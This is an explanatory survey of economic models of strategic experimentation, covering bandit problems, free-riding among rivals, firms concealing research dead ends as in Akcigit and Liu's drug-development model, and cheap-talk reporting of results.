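# Concealed results and the disclosure of failures among competing experimenters

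## Risky experiments, beliefs and what rivals can see

When several organisations try the same uncertain thing, each learns from its own results and could also learn from the others' if it saw them. Suppose two drug companies are testing the same compound, and one drops it after early studies show that it is toxic. If that company publishes the finding, the other can stop at once. If not, the other keeps paying for tests to learn what the first already knows, and may expose more animals or patients to the compound. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, describe this as typical of pharmaceutical research, where competing firms try similar compounds and abandon them for toxicity or lack of effect. The same situation arises when scientists leave negative studies unpublished, when sponsors do not report clinical trials, and when AI developers see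 a system fail in testing and do not disclose it.

Economists call the subject strategic experimentation. They model it with the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts he does not fully know. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, trace the one-gambler version to Thompson (1933) and Robbins (1952), and credit Bolton and Harris (1999) with the first version in which several players learn from one another.

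Theoretical results on concealment seem to conflict. In Akcigit and Liu's model, concealment wastes a great deal of effort. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, find that players who cannot see each other's results experiment more than players who can, and in some equilibria more than would be best for the group. To explain how both can be true, this section starts with a single experimenter and then adds a second who sees everything.

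### One safe option and one risky option

Renault and colleagues use a version simple enough to solve by hand. The safe option (the literature calls options "arms") has a known return, which they set at zero. The risky option costs c per use and is either good or bad. Chance determines its quality at the start, and no player knows it. A bad risky option never pays anything. A good one pays m with probability λ on each use and nothing otherwise, so it earns g = λm − c per use on average. They assume that g is positive, since otherwise nobody would use the risky option. An experiment is one use of the risky option while its quality is still uncertain.

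A single payment of m settles the question, because a bad option never pays. A failure settles much less, since a good option also fails most of the time when λ is small. A player who starts with probability p that the option is good revises it by Bayes' rule, and after n failures the probability is

p(1−λ)ⁿ / (p(1−λ)ⁿ + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that the option is good but has failed n times. The denominator adds the probability that the option is bad, in which case n failures were certain.

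Suppose that λ = 0.2, m = 10 and c = 1, and that the player starts at p = 0.5. A good option then earns 1 per use on average. Each failure lowers the belief, from 0.50 to 0.44, 0.39, 0.34, 0.29, 0.25, 0.21 and, after the seventh, 0.17.

In the two-option model bad news builds up slowly, which is closer to a treatment that has not yet worked in the first few patients than to the toxic compound. Akcigit and Liu's model fits the compound better, because there one bad result can show that a whole line of research is a dead end, as the finding that the compound is toxic does.

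### Where a lone experimenter stops

How long should one player go on? Renault and colleagues show that the best plan is a cut-off: experiment while the belief is above some value p∗, and take the safe option for good once it drops below. At p∗ the player is indifferent between giving up now and running exactly one more experiment before giving up. Write δ for the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives a period later. The indifference condition is then

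(1−δ)(p∗λm − c) + δp∗λg = 0

The first term is the expected immediate result of the experiment, which is a loss at low beliefs. The second is the chance of a success multiplied by what a success is worth, namely the use of a good option in every later period. Solving for p∗ gives

p∗ = c(1−δ) / (c(1−δ) + g(1−δ(1−λ)))

With δ = 0.9, the cutoff belief in the example is 0.1/0.38, or about 0.26. The player's belief is 0.29 after four failures and 0.25 after five, so the player runs five experiments and quits. A player who cared only about the immediate payoff would need a belief of at least c/(λm) = 0.5 and would quit after one failure. The other four experiments are worth running only for the information they might provide.

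Even though quitting at the cut-off is the best policy, a player who follows it will abandon roughly one good option in three, because a good option fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) note in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that such mistakes become rarer as the player becomes more patient or the prize larger.

### Two players who see everything

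If two firms take turns choosing whether to try the same risky option, and each sees the other's choices and results, they share the same belief about the option. A rival's failure lowers that belief exactly as much as a firm's own failure does.

A planner who wants to maximize the firms' combined payoff can act every half-period, because the firms alternate. The discount factor over half a period is √δ, so the planner's cut-off p∗∗ is given by the same formula with √δ in place of δ. In the example, p∗∗ is about 0.18, and the planner stops after seven failures.

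Without coordination, the two firms together run five experiments on a bad option, the same number that one firm would run alone. Renault and colleagues prove that the two totals are equal in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of plans from which neither firm gains by departing alone). The second firm therefore shares the expense of the experiments but does not add to what anyone learns.

The result depends little on whether the players take turns. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, let the two players move at the same time and find that the total number of experiments can differ by at most one from the number a lone player would run. For the simplest case, they reason backwards. Some experiment must be the last, and whoever runs it knows that nobody will follow it up if it fails. That player therefore faces the same choice as a player acting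 alone, who goes ahead only at a belief of p∗ or more.

The gap between five and seven arises because the firm that runs an experiment pays for it, while every firm can benefit if it succeeds. The next table shows, for the running example, what one further experiment costs the firm that runs it and what each firm can expect to gain later if it succeeds.

| Failures so far | Belief that the option is good | Immediate expected loss on the next experiment | Later gain to the firm that runs it | Later gain to the other firm |
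|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

After five failures, the next experiment would cost a firm 0.51 and bring it 0.44, so the firm declines, even though the two firms together would gain 0.91. This is free-riding. The firm that experiments bears the whole cost and gets about half of the benefit, and each firm would rather rely on the other's results. The combined gain drops below the cost of the next experiment only after seven failures, when the gain is 0.64. If the firms ran seven experiments instead of five, the chance of abandoning a good option would fall from 33% to 21%.

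With more parties the shortfall grows. Cripps and colleagues work in continuous time, where N parties each have a safe option with steady return s and a risky one that returns G on average if it is good. With μ for the discount rate divided by the rate at which successes arrive, the planner's cut-off is

μs / ((μ + N)(G − s) + μs)

which falls as N rises, since more parties stand to profit from a success. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, the parties stop at the value for N = 1 however many they are. One might expect a party to experiment a little longer in order to spur the others on, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect. It fails here because only a success would make the others keener, and after a success the first party has nothing left to learn from them.

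Free-riding also delays experiments. After four failures, one more experiment is worth running even for a single firm. The firm whose turn it is would net 0.10 by running it, but if it passes up its turn and the rival runs the experiment half a period later, it gets the 0.52 at no cost. Renault and colleagues show that at such beliefs, experimenting whenever the belief is above p∗ is not an equilibrium plan, and that equilibrium fixes the number of experiments but not their timing. In the continuous-time equilibrium of Cripps and colleagues, the parties use the risky option less and less as they grow more pessimistic, and without a success the belief approaches the cut-off but never reaches it.

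### How solid the benchmark is

The published version of that model, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, is the standard reference for the claim that players who see everything experiment too little. The claim covers players whose behaviour depends only on the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, drop that restriction and let players punish a shirker by ceasing to experiment. If news about the risky option arrives as a continuous, noisy drift in its returns, the threat works and the efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium. The threat fails when a single success is conclusive, because after a success everyone, including the punishers, wants the risky option. Hoelzemann and Klein describe the best equilibrium in that case, in which all players experiment at full speed but still stop at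 the lone player's cut-off. This removes the delay, but the players still experiment too little overall.

Cripps and colleagues found one way around the shortfall. The players swap the roles of experimenter and free-rider infinitely often in a finite stretch of time, so nobody ever runs the last experiment. No pair of firms could do this, and Hörner and colleagues regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no counterpart when players act at separate moments.

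People in laboratories behave partly as the theory predicts. Hoelzemann and Klein compared groups whose members all had a risky option of the same quality with groups in which each member's option was drawn separately, so members could learn nothing from each other. Subjects with a common option experimented less, especially at beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding, and they earned more. They also tended to take turns, with one person experimenting at a time. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, however, Brütt (2025) found that pairs who shared the prize from any success largely overcame free-riding. They put in more effort when their partner could see it, although the theory predicted less. She thinks they were leading by example. Neither experiment had subjects compete for a prize, and Brütt's pairs were openly a team, so her result is weak evidence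 about rivals.

### Learning from others and competing with them

In the benchmark, the firms affect each other only through an information externality, meaning that one firm's experiment benefits the others by teaching them something. Two drug companies that sell in separate countries come close to this case. Neither loses sales if the other succeeds, and neither loses anything by reporting a failure. Heidhues and colleagues show that players in this position are willing to tell each other the truth even when nobody can check it.

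Under payoff rivalry, one company's gain lowers what is left for the other, as when both want the same patent. A year that one spends on a toxic compound then gives the other a year's head start. In Akcigit and Liu's model, the whole prize goes to whichever firm succeeds first, so firms keep their dead ends secret. Payoffs can also be shared, as in *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011), where the players work on one project together and, as Brütt explains, a success benefits every member of the team. This adds a second motive to free-ride, since each player would leave the work to the others even if there were nothing to learn.

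We therefore cannot assume that a finding about concealment in a model with only an information externality also holds for competitors for a patent. Much of the disagreement about whether secrecy does harm comes from this difference between the two settings.

### What a rival may not see

The remaining differences between the models are in what firms can observe and communicate. A firm may see that its rival is still running tests but not how they turned out, or it may see the results that become public but not how hard the rival is working or on what. Some models allow cheap talk (costless messages that nobody can verify), and others allow no communication. In two further models, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille in 2007 and by Murto and Välimäki in 2011, results are private and a player who stops can never come back, so other players can learn from a decision to quit.

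| What others can see | Messages between the parties | How payoffs are linked | Who studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and results | Not needed to share results | Through information only | Keller and colleagues; the public cases in Heidhues and colleagues and Renault and colleagues |
| Choices, not results | None | Through information only | Renault and colleagues; with permanent exit, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, and Murto and Välimäki |
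| Choices, not results | Cheap talk | Through information only | Heidhues and colleagues |
| Results, not effort | None | A success pays everyone | Bonatti and Hörner |
| Successes, but neither choices nor dead ends | None | The first success takes the prize | Akcigit and Liu |

Three kinds of loss recur in these settings, besides the shortfall in the number of experiments. Dead-end duplication is work on a line that a rival already knows to be worthless, like the second company's tests of the toxic compound. Early switching is the opposite error. A firm that has found nothing itself and has seen no patent from its rival infers that the line is poor, and leaves it when it may still be good. Akcigit and Liu find that both losses disappear once the firms share what they know. The third loss, delay, can occur without secrecy, as when the two firms each wait after their fourth failure for the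 other to pay for the next experiment. Hidden effort can also cause delay. The partners in Bonatti and Hörner's model procrastinate, and the more partners there are, the longer the project takes to succeed.

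## Firms that hide dead ends from a rival

Under payoff rivalry, a firm that has found a dead end gains for as long as its rival keeps pursuing it. Akcigit and Liu presented a model of this incentive in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (2011) and published the final version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2016.

### Two lines of research

In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms can each work on either a risky or a safe line of research, but only one at a time. Work on the risky line ends either in a success worth Π or in proof that the line is a dead end, which is worth nothing. The safe line can only end in success, worth a smaller amount, π. Their example of a risky line is an untried approach to HIV or cancer, and their example of a safe one is a small improvement to an existing drug. On both lines, the first firm to succeed takes the whole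 prize.

The safe line is safe only in the size of its prize, since outcomes arrive at random times on both lines. The weaker firm finds them at an average rate of λ₁ a month and the stronger firm at a higher rate, λ₂. A firm's rate is the same on both lines, whether the risky line is good or a dead end. Each outcome costs c on average, whichever firm finds it. The initial probability that the risky line is good is μ₀ (μ stands for a belief from here on). The model requires μ₀Π > π > c, so that the risky line is the better bet at first and the safe line is still worth pursuing. Both firms begin on the risky line. Either may move to the safe line or quit, but neither can return to a line it has left.

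Each firm sees the other's successes, because a firm must patent a success to collect its prize. Neither firm sees which line the other is working on or whether the other has found a dead end. Akcigit and Liu compare this secrecy with that of Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in private for eight years and published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing.

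A planner in charge of both firms would keep them both on the risky line until one found an outcome, and then move both to the safe line. Splitting them between the lines is never better. Waiting does not make the planner more pessimistic, because outcomes arrive equally fast on good lines and dead ends. Competing firms that shared their dead ends would do the same. The free-riding that held back Keller and colleagues' players is absent because a firm gains nothing from a rival's success, which takes the prize away.

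### Why the finder keeps quiet

Suppose the weaker firm finds that the risky line is a dead end. If it tells its rival, both move to the safe line and race for π. With Λ for the two speeds added together and r for the monthly discount rate, the race is worth

w = λ₁(π−c) / (Λ+r)

to the weaker firm. If it tells nobody, the stronger firm stays on the risky line until it finds the dead end for itself, and the weaker firm meanwhile has the safe line to itself. That is worth

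v = w × (1 + λ₂/(Λ+r))

which is always more than w. In Akcigit and Liu's drug example, λ₁ is 0.026, λ₂ is 0.065, r is 0.004, π is $87 million and c is $63 million. The weaker firm can then expect $6.6 million if it reports the dead end and $11.1 million if it moves to the safe line in silence. The stronger firm has the same incentive: an early dead end is worth $16.4 million to it if reported and $20.8 million if hidden. If the rival has already found the dead end, a report tells it nothing new, so silence costs the finder nothing in that case either.

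Akcigit and Liu show that firms in their model publish their successes at once, though they never publish their failures. A firm that succeeds on the risky line could also keep its rival busy there by delaying its patent, but the rival might reach the same success during the delay and take Π. The firm would gain only a better chance at the smaller prize.

### What a rival's silence means

Because each firm knows that the other would hide a dead end, it treats the absence of a patent as bad news. Take the weaker firm's position after t months in which it has found nothing and seen no patent, and write λ for the stronger firm's speed. If the risky line is good, the only explanation for the silence is that the stronger firm has found no outcome, which has probability e^(−λt). If the line is a dead end, there is another explanation. The stronger firm may have found the dead end, moved to the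 safe line and not yet succeeded there. In that case it has had exactly one outcome in t months, and the probability of this is λt·e^(−λt). Bayes' rule then gives

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + (1−μ₀)(1+λt)e^(−λt)) = μ₀ / (1 + (1−μ₀)λt)

The weaker firm's own lack of results does not appear in the formula because it would be equally likely on a good line and on a dead end. The firm is pessimistic only because of its rival's silence.

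In the drug example μ₀ is one in six, so the weaker firm's belief starts at 17% and falls to 10% after a year, 7% after two years and about 6% after three. The decline slows because, if the risky line is a dead end, the rival has probably left it by then and has no further news about it to hide. After three years the weaker firm sees about a two in three chance that its rival has secretly moved to the safe line.

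If one firm patents the safe line at a time when neither firm would leave the risky line without finding a dead end, its rival concludes that the risky line is worthless. Both firms then quit, since no prize remains.

### When the weaker firm gives up

The same three years of silence lower the stronger firm's belief only to 9%, since a slow rival might easily have found nothing in that time. In Akcigit and Liu's equilibrium, the stronger firm leaves the risky line only after an outcome or a revealing patent, while the weaker firm leaves at a fixed date T even if it has learned nothing.

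At that date, the next outcome is worth the same to the weaker firm on either line. On the risky line, in the drug example, it has about a 6% chance of a $1.4 billion prize, worth $79 million on average. After the outcome it can still race for the safe prize, which adds $6.6 million, and it may find that the stronger firm has not yet arrived there, which adds another $1.3 million. The total is $87 million, the same as the safe prize. Solving for the date gives

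T = (1 / ((1−μ₀)λ₂)) × ((μ₀Π + (1−μ₀)(v−w)) / (π−w) − 1)

or 36 months. The weaker firm stays longer if the risky line looks better at the start or carries a larger prize. It leaves earlier if the safe prize is larger or the rival is faster, because the silence of a fast rival is stronger evidence of a dead end.

Akcigit and Liu prove that this is the only pure-strategy outcome when the firms' speeds and the two prizes differ enough. If the firms or the prizes are nearly equal, the firms might instead coordinate on which one leaves, or leave at random.

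### Duplication and early switching

The weaker firm can lose at most T months pursuing a dead end that its rival has already found. The stronger firm has no set date for giving up, so it may lose much more, but this happens less often because it usually finds the dead end first.

Only the weaker firm switches early, when it leaves at T and neither firm has found anything. A planner would have kept both firms on the line until they knew whether it was a dead end, even if it turned out to be one.

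In almost 12% of Akcigit and Liu's simulated contests, the weaker firm reaches month 36 without finding an outcome or seeing one. The model's arrival rates imply that the stronger firm has also found nothing in about a third of those cases, and that the line is good in only about one in eighteen of them. Firms in the example therefore rarely switch away from a good line early, doing so in well under 1% of all contests. They often duplicate dead ends, because five in six risky lines are dead ends and the firms seldom discover them at the same time.

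### The drug example

Akcigit and Liu chose these values to resemble the clinical-trial stage of drug development in the late 1990s. They took the one-in-six chance of success from a 2011 report by the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the industry's trade association. The stronger firm represents the top 3% of listed drug companies by research spending, and the weaker firm the next 3%. The 2011 and 2013 working papers give identical results.

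| | Dead ends hidden | Dead ends shared |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's time on the risky line, per contest | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Stronger firm's time on the risky line, per contest | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Both firms' time on risky lines, per successful drug | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Both firms' spending on risky lines, per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

The 14.9 and 11 years are firm-years. They add up both firms' work on every risky line until the next success, including the lines that fail, so they are not the time a patient would wait for the drug.

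Akcigit and Liu also report that the weaker firm wastes an average of 9.6 months of work and the stronger firm 11.4 months. These averages must cover only the contests in which duplication occurs. Over all contests, secrecy adds just 5.2 months to the weaker firm's time on the risky line and 2.9 months to the stronger firm's.

In this model, secrecy leads firms to do about 37% more work on the risky line per contest, but the extra work mostly rediscovers what one of them already knows. A secretive industry would therefore look bolder than an open one if we measured only the hours or dollars spent on risky research.

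### Why one dollar is enough

Secrecy does harm even when the safe line is worth almost nothing. When Akcigit and Liu reduced the line's net value, π−c, to $1, the firms still lost $19.3 million, or 12% of the $162.9 million they could have created by sharing. At a net value of $10 million, the loss was $22 million, or 13%. Their formulas give a loss of about $25 million, or 14%, at the main example's net value of $24 million.

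The loss hardly shrinks, because the safe prize determines whether firms hide their dead ends, while the cost of research determines how much the hiding wastes. With one dollar at stake, a firm that finds a dead end can gain about 19 cents by concealing it. Its rival then continues on the risky line, where it spends an average of $63 million to find an outcome worth nothing. If it had spent the same amount on the safe line, it would at least have earned the money back.

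Akcigit and Liu describe the jump as a discontinuity, because a firm loses nothing by sharing when the net value of the safe line is exactly zero. It gains nothing either, so the waste disappears at zero only if indifferent firms choose to share. Just above zero, the incentive to hide a failure is very weak. A firm that expected even a dollar's worth of goodwill from publishing a failure would publish it, and a firm that had to pay someone to write it up would keep quiet whether or not it had a rival. The one-dollar case shows that a small private gain can cause a large loss, but it is a poor guide to how firms with almost nothing at stake would behave. The $24 million case is more informative, because the weaker firm gains about $4.5 million by hiding an early dead end, which goodwill is unlikely to outweigh.

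Nearly all of the loss comes from duplication. With $10 million at stake on the safe line, early switching accounts for only $44,000 of the loss. Akcigit and Liu warn against dismissing early switching because this figure is small, since their totals exclude the harm to patients when a good drug arrives late. They put the delay at almost four years, which is hard to reconcile with their arrival rates. At those rates, the stronger firm needs about 15 months on average to find an outcome once the weaker firm has left, compared with 11 months for the two together.

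### Paying for dead ends

If hiding a dead end is worth a few million dollars to the firm that found it, and disclosing it would save the industry more, the rival could in principle buy the information. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem with such sales in 1962. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it.

Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator. Both firms deposit money in advance, and the first to report a dead end receives a fixed payment from the other's deposit. The payment must be large enough that a firm would rather report a dead end than leave the scheme and compete in secret. It must also deter the firm from delaying its report while it works on the safe line in the hope of winning both the safe prize and the payment. Each firm must also expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Suitable payments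 always exist because sharing increases the firms' combined payoff, and the payments can divide the gain between them.

The payments are small compared with the waste they prevent. With $10 million at stake on the safe line, the cheapest scheme pays $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger firm for reporting a dead end, and it recovers the full $22 million of waste. The weaker firm receives more because its report brings a faster competitor onto the safe line. With one dollar at stake, 50 cents for the weaker firm and 20 cents for the stronger firm are enough.

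All this depends on verifiable disclosure, meaning evidence that a firm can withhold but cannot fake. Akcigit and Liu assume that firms can prove a dead end by handing over their results and data. Without proof, a firm that had not found a dead end could report one, collect the payment and have a promising line of research to itself. Toxicity data might be sufficient proof, but it would be harder to prove that a drug does not work, since a trial can also fail because of the dose or the choice of patients.

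Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical. The mediator would need to know both firms' speeds, their costs and the value of each prize. They also assume that if one firm leaves, the other does not change its opinion of the risky line, although a real competitor would wonder what the departing firm had found.

The closest existing arrangements they mention do not involve payments between rivals. Academic journals publish impossibility results, which gives mathematicians credit for proving that an approach cannot work. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, scientists who refused to share human genome data online received no grant money. A funder can impose such a condition on researchers who need its grants, but not on a company that pays for its own research.

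### How much depends on the assumptions

Full sharing is efficient, and a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results, because the model assumes that good outcomes and dead ends arrive equally fast. If dead ends usually come to light sooner than successes, as they might when toxicity appears before any benefit, a firm that has found nothing has some reason for hope. If the weaker firm found dead ends twice as fast as in the example, with everything else unchanged, its belief after 36 months would be about 13% instead of 6%, and it would have no reason to leave yet. If successes come sooner than dead ends, the firm's own lack of results adds to its pessimism, and some of the switching would happen even under full sharing. Akcigit and Liu expect their qualitative conclusions to hold in both cases but leave the analysis to later work. The incentive to hide a dead end should remain, because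 it comes from the race on the safe line, but the date T and the loss from early switching are much less certain.

The ban on returning to an abandoned line simplifies what each firm can infer from the other's silence and makes early switching permanent. When the weaker firm leaves at month 36, an outcome on the risky line is still worth $79 million to it on average, compared with a cost of $63 million. A firm that won the safe prize soon afterwards would therefore want to go back. In an appendix, Akcigit and Liu partly relax the rule by letting firms start on the safe line and move to the risky one later. A firm can then bluff by winning the safe prize early so that its rival believes the risky line is a dead end and quits. They show that the bluff is unprofitable when the risky prize is large enough.

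The firms in the model also drop a line as soon as the evidence justifies it, and there is reason to doubt that drug companies do. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied delays in clinical trials that were unrelated to the quality of the drug. After such a delay, companies were substantially less likely to end the project, particularly when the chief executive had personally started it. Companies that hold on to projects this way would switch early less often than the model predicts. They might also be slow to act on a rival's dead end, in which case sharing would save less than the calculations suggest.

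Another simplification is that both firms work on exactly the same risky line, so a dead end for one is a dead end for the other. Akcigit and Liu themselves describe companies in the industry as trying similar compounds. If one compound proves toxic, a similar one may still be safe, and the rival's tests are then partly new research. The calculated waste is therefore closer to an upper limit for firms whose projects overlap only partly.

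The dollar figures are the weakest part of the work. Akcigit and Liu chose the model's parameters so that the version with secrecy would match the industry's reported costs and development times. Nobody observed how often companies repeat each other's failures, so the duplication in the results follows from that choice and the model's assumptions. One target also fits poorly. The trade association's 10 to 15 years is the time from first laboratory work to approval for one drug, whereas the model's 14.9 years is the combined work of two firms on several lines. The calibration is also meant to cover only clinical trials, which are harder to hide than laboratory screening, where companies discard thousands of compounds and record the failures in private databases.

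The two working papers differ on how much of a drug's cost comes from duplication. In 2011 Akcigit and Liu wrote that most of the cost comes from early failed attempts. In 2013 they made the much stronger claim that most of it comes from firms repeating each other's failed attempts. Their own example does not support this, since sharing every dead end lowers spending per drug by only 23%.

They also point to the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research, which fell by more than 90% between the early 1960s and the early 2000s, as a hint of severe duplication. In the model, this ratio falls when drugs become more valuable, because the weaker firm then stays longer on lines that may already be dead. It also falls when good lines become scarcer, which would raise the cost of each drug even if companies shared everything they knew. The decline therefore cannot show how much of the extra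 cost is due to secrecy.

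## Rivals who can tell each other their results

The firms in Akcigit and Liu's model keep quiet because they profit from hiding dead ends. Heidhues and colleagues study parties who neither gain nor lose when another party succeeds. They give the example of two diners with the same tastes who wonder whether a restaurant's new dish is good. Each can try it, watch whether the other orders it again, and ask how it was. Two drug companies that test the same compound for sale in separate countries are in much the same position.

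In each round of the model, both companies can send a message before choosing simultaneously between the safe and the risky option. Each company sees the other's choice but not its result. The messages are cheap talk, so a company can claim a success it has not had. As in the benchmark with public results, one success proves that the risky option is good.

### Why honest reports are possible

Heidhues and colleagues show that a company that has seen only failures would learn nothing from its rival's experiments if it falsely announced a success. The company might lie to keep its rival testing while it saves its own money and waits for the results. But a rival that believes the announcement is certain that the option is good, so it uses the option in every later round, whatever happens, and stops reporting. Its choices then no longer depend on its results, so the liar cannot infer the results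 from them.

A company that really has had a success is indifferent between reporting it and hiding it, because it will use the successful option from then on, has nothing left to learn, and earns the same whatever its rival does. It is therefore willing to tell the truth, but any cost of reporting, or any loss from the rival's success, would make it prefer to stay silent.

Heidhues and colleagues conclude that for every equilibrium with public results, there is a matching one with private results in which the companies talk to each other and run the same experiments with the same outcomes. Privacy does no harm, but the free-riding returns if the companies report honestly after every round.

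### A plan to report later

Surprisingly, the companies can do better with private results than with public ones, but they need to stay silent for an agreed number of rounds and then report once.

Suppose a good option succeeds 10% of the time, a success pays 10, each use costs 0.7, the discount factor is 0.75 and both companies start with a belief of 0.8. The expected immediate return on one use is the belief minus 0.7. The formulas of Heidhues and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.64 for a lone company, which stops after eight failures. A planner directing both companies to test side by side would use a cut-off of 0.60 and stop after ten failures, or five rounds. When results are public, no equilibrium reaches ten failures, because the two companies' total can exceed the lone company's by at most one.

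Under the plan, both companies test for five rounds without reporting their results. At the start of the sixth, each announces whether it has had a success. If either has, both use the option from then on; otherwise, both stop. Nothing is lost by withholding results during the first five rounds, because the planner would have had both companies test in those rounds anyway. Compared with stopping after eight failures, the plan lowers the chance of abandoning a good option from 43% to 35%. But it raises the companies' expected payoff by less than 2%, because the option already looks poor by the fifth round.

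The difficulty is stopping a company from skipping a test and collecting its rival's report later. Heidhues and colleagues offer two ways to prevent this.

### Punishing a pause through beliefs

In the first construction, a company that sees its rival pause concludes that the rival has already had a success and has become careless. The company then uses the risky option forever and reports nothing. The rival can learn nothing more from it and has to continue alone, which is worth less than staying with the plan.

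Nobody can interpret a pause in the first round this way, because the company that paused has not yet tested anything. After such a pause, the other company reports its result honestly and the two carry on as if results were public. That is a milder punishment, so the construction needs a fairly optimistic prior, though the threshold is somewhat below the myopic cut-off (0.7 in the example), the belief at which a test just breaks even immediately. Shorter rounds also help, since a company saves less by skipping one. For any prior above the planner's cut-off, the plan is an equilibrium if the rounds are short enough.

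The punishment depends on rivals believing that a company that pauses knows the option is good. This belief is odd, because a company that knew this would lose money by pausing. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, exclude such beliefs from their own version of the game. They require a player who sees a rival choose the safe option to infer that all the rival's earlier experiments failed. Sequential equilibrium, a standard test of whether beliefs are consistent with strategies, allows the odd belief, but they note that its leading refinements rule it out.

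### Why silence keeps companies testing

Heidhues and colleagues accept that readers may find the first construction unconvincing, and they build a second on what they call pessimistic beliefs. A company that is still uncertain about the option now interprets its rival's pause as a sign that the rival has had only failures. The companies keep testing because each learns more slowly from its own failures than it would from both companies' failures together.

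| Round | Belief if both companies' failures are shared | Expected immediate return | Belief from own failures only | Expected immediate return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.63 | −0.07 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| After round 5 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If the companies share every failure, a test in the fourth round costs more than its expected immediate return, and each company would rather leave it to the other. By the fifth round, the belief has fallen below the lone company's cut-off, and neither will test. Under the plan, each company sees the other testing but learns nothing from it, because both would be testing regardless of their results. After five failures of its own, a company's belief is still 0.70, so every test up to then has looked worthwhile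 for its immediate return alone. When the companies report, their ten combined failures lower the belief to 0.58, and both stop.

A company that skips a round therefore gives up a test it expected to be profitable. It also ends the silence early. Both companies report at the start of the next round and continue as they would with public results, which leaves them no better off than under the plan.

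This works only if the prior is high enough for a company on its own to stay above the myopic cut-off until the planner would stop. In terms of odds, where a belief of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, each failure divides the odds by the same amount, and two companies' failures bring them down twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Apart from rounding to whole rounds, the condition is

prior odds ≥ (odds at the myopic cut-off)² / (odds at the planner's cut-off)

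In the example the prior must be at least 0.798, so the prior of 0.8 is barely high enough. When the companies are more patient, the planner's cut-off is lower and the prior must be higher. With the values used earlier for the benchmark, the second construction requires a prior of about 0.83 if both players move at once. The benchmark's prior was 0.5, which is enough for the first construction. The second construction still requires an optimistic prior when rounds are shorter.

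The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Heidhues and colleagues show that, for some lower priors, a shorter silence still produces more experiments than public results would, though fewer than the planner wants. The second construction is easier to sustain with more companies, because the planner needs fewer rounds and each company's own belief falls no faster than before.

### What happens after a false announcement

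Pessimistic beliefs answer the objection about pauses, but not another objection that Renault and colleagues raise. In the equilibria of Heidhues and colleagues, a company that has heard its rival announce a success still believes the announcement even if the rival then switches to the safe option. Pessimistic beliefs do not prevent this, because they apply only to companies that are still uncertain.

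Suppose that both companies in the example have failed five times and that one falsely announces a success. The other reports its failures but tests again in the sixth round because it believes the announcement, while the liar takes the safe option. If the honest company then realised that it had been deceived, it would continue only if its sixth test had succeeded. The liar could therefore infer the result of that test, without paying for it, by seeing whether the honest company continued. Lying would then benefit the company that did it, and honest reporting would break down.

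Verifiable disclosure would prevent this lie, since a company could refuse to believe a claimed success until it saw the data. Heidhues and colleagues point out that both constructions still work when successes can be proved. Their result is therefore more convincing for laboratories that can exchange data than for rivals who have only each other's word.

Talk matters little when everyone follows the plan. The companies could replace their single report with one round in which each uses the risky option only if it has had a success. Heidhues and colleagues need talk mainly to give the companies a simple way to continue after one of them departs from the plan.

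### Later versions and conclusive bad news

With more than two companies, the 2012 proofs also require that a good option is not too likely to succeed in any one round. Heidhues and colleagues state this condition alongside the optimistic prior in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2015. They also show that two messages are enough, so a company need only say whether it has had a success.

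The 2015 version also shows that when results are public, the players stop at the lone player's cut-off even if a mediator helps them coordinate. Talk alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, which depends on the players being able to keep their results from each other for a time.

Heidhues and colleagues also outline a version in which a test can prove the option worthless, for example by revealing toxicity. A company with such proof will earn nothing from the option whatever its rival does, so it is willing to disclose the result. Under the delayed plan, companies would report this proof at once but hold back successes until the agreed round. The argument requires successes on a good option to be more frequent than conclusive bad news on a bad one, so that an ordinary failure still makes a company more pessimistic.

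### When reporting costs something

In *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems*, Marlats and Ménager (2011) add a cost of communication to the continuous-time model of Keller and colleagues. Players can show or withhold their choices and results, but they cannot lie about them. The paper compares three arrangements.

In the first arrangement, players exchange information only while both are paying. If the cost is not too high, they exchange results at intermediate beliefs. They do not do so when they are very optimistic, because news would hardly change what they do, or when they are so pessimistic that neither is experimenting. In the second arrangement, a player pays to see the other's results. This also allows an equilibrium in which one player experiments while the other pays to watch, and they later swap roles.

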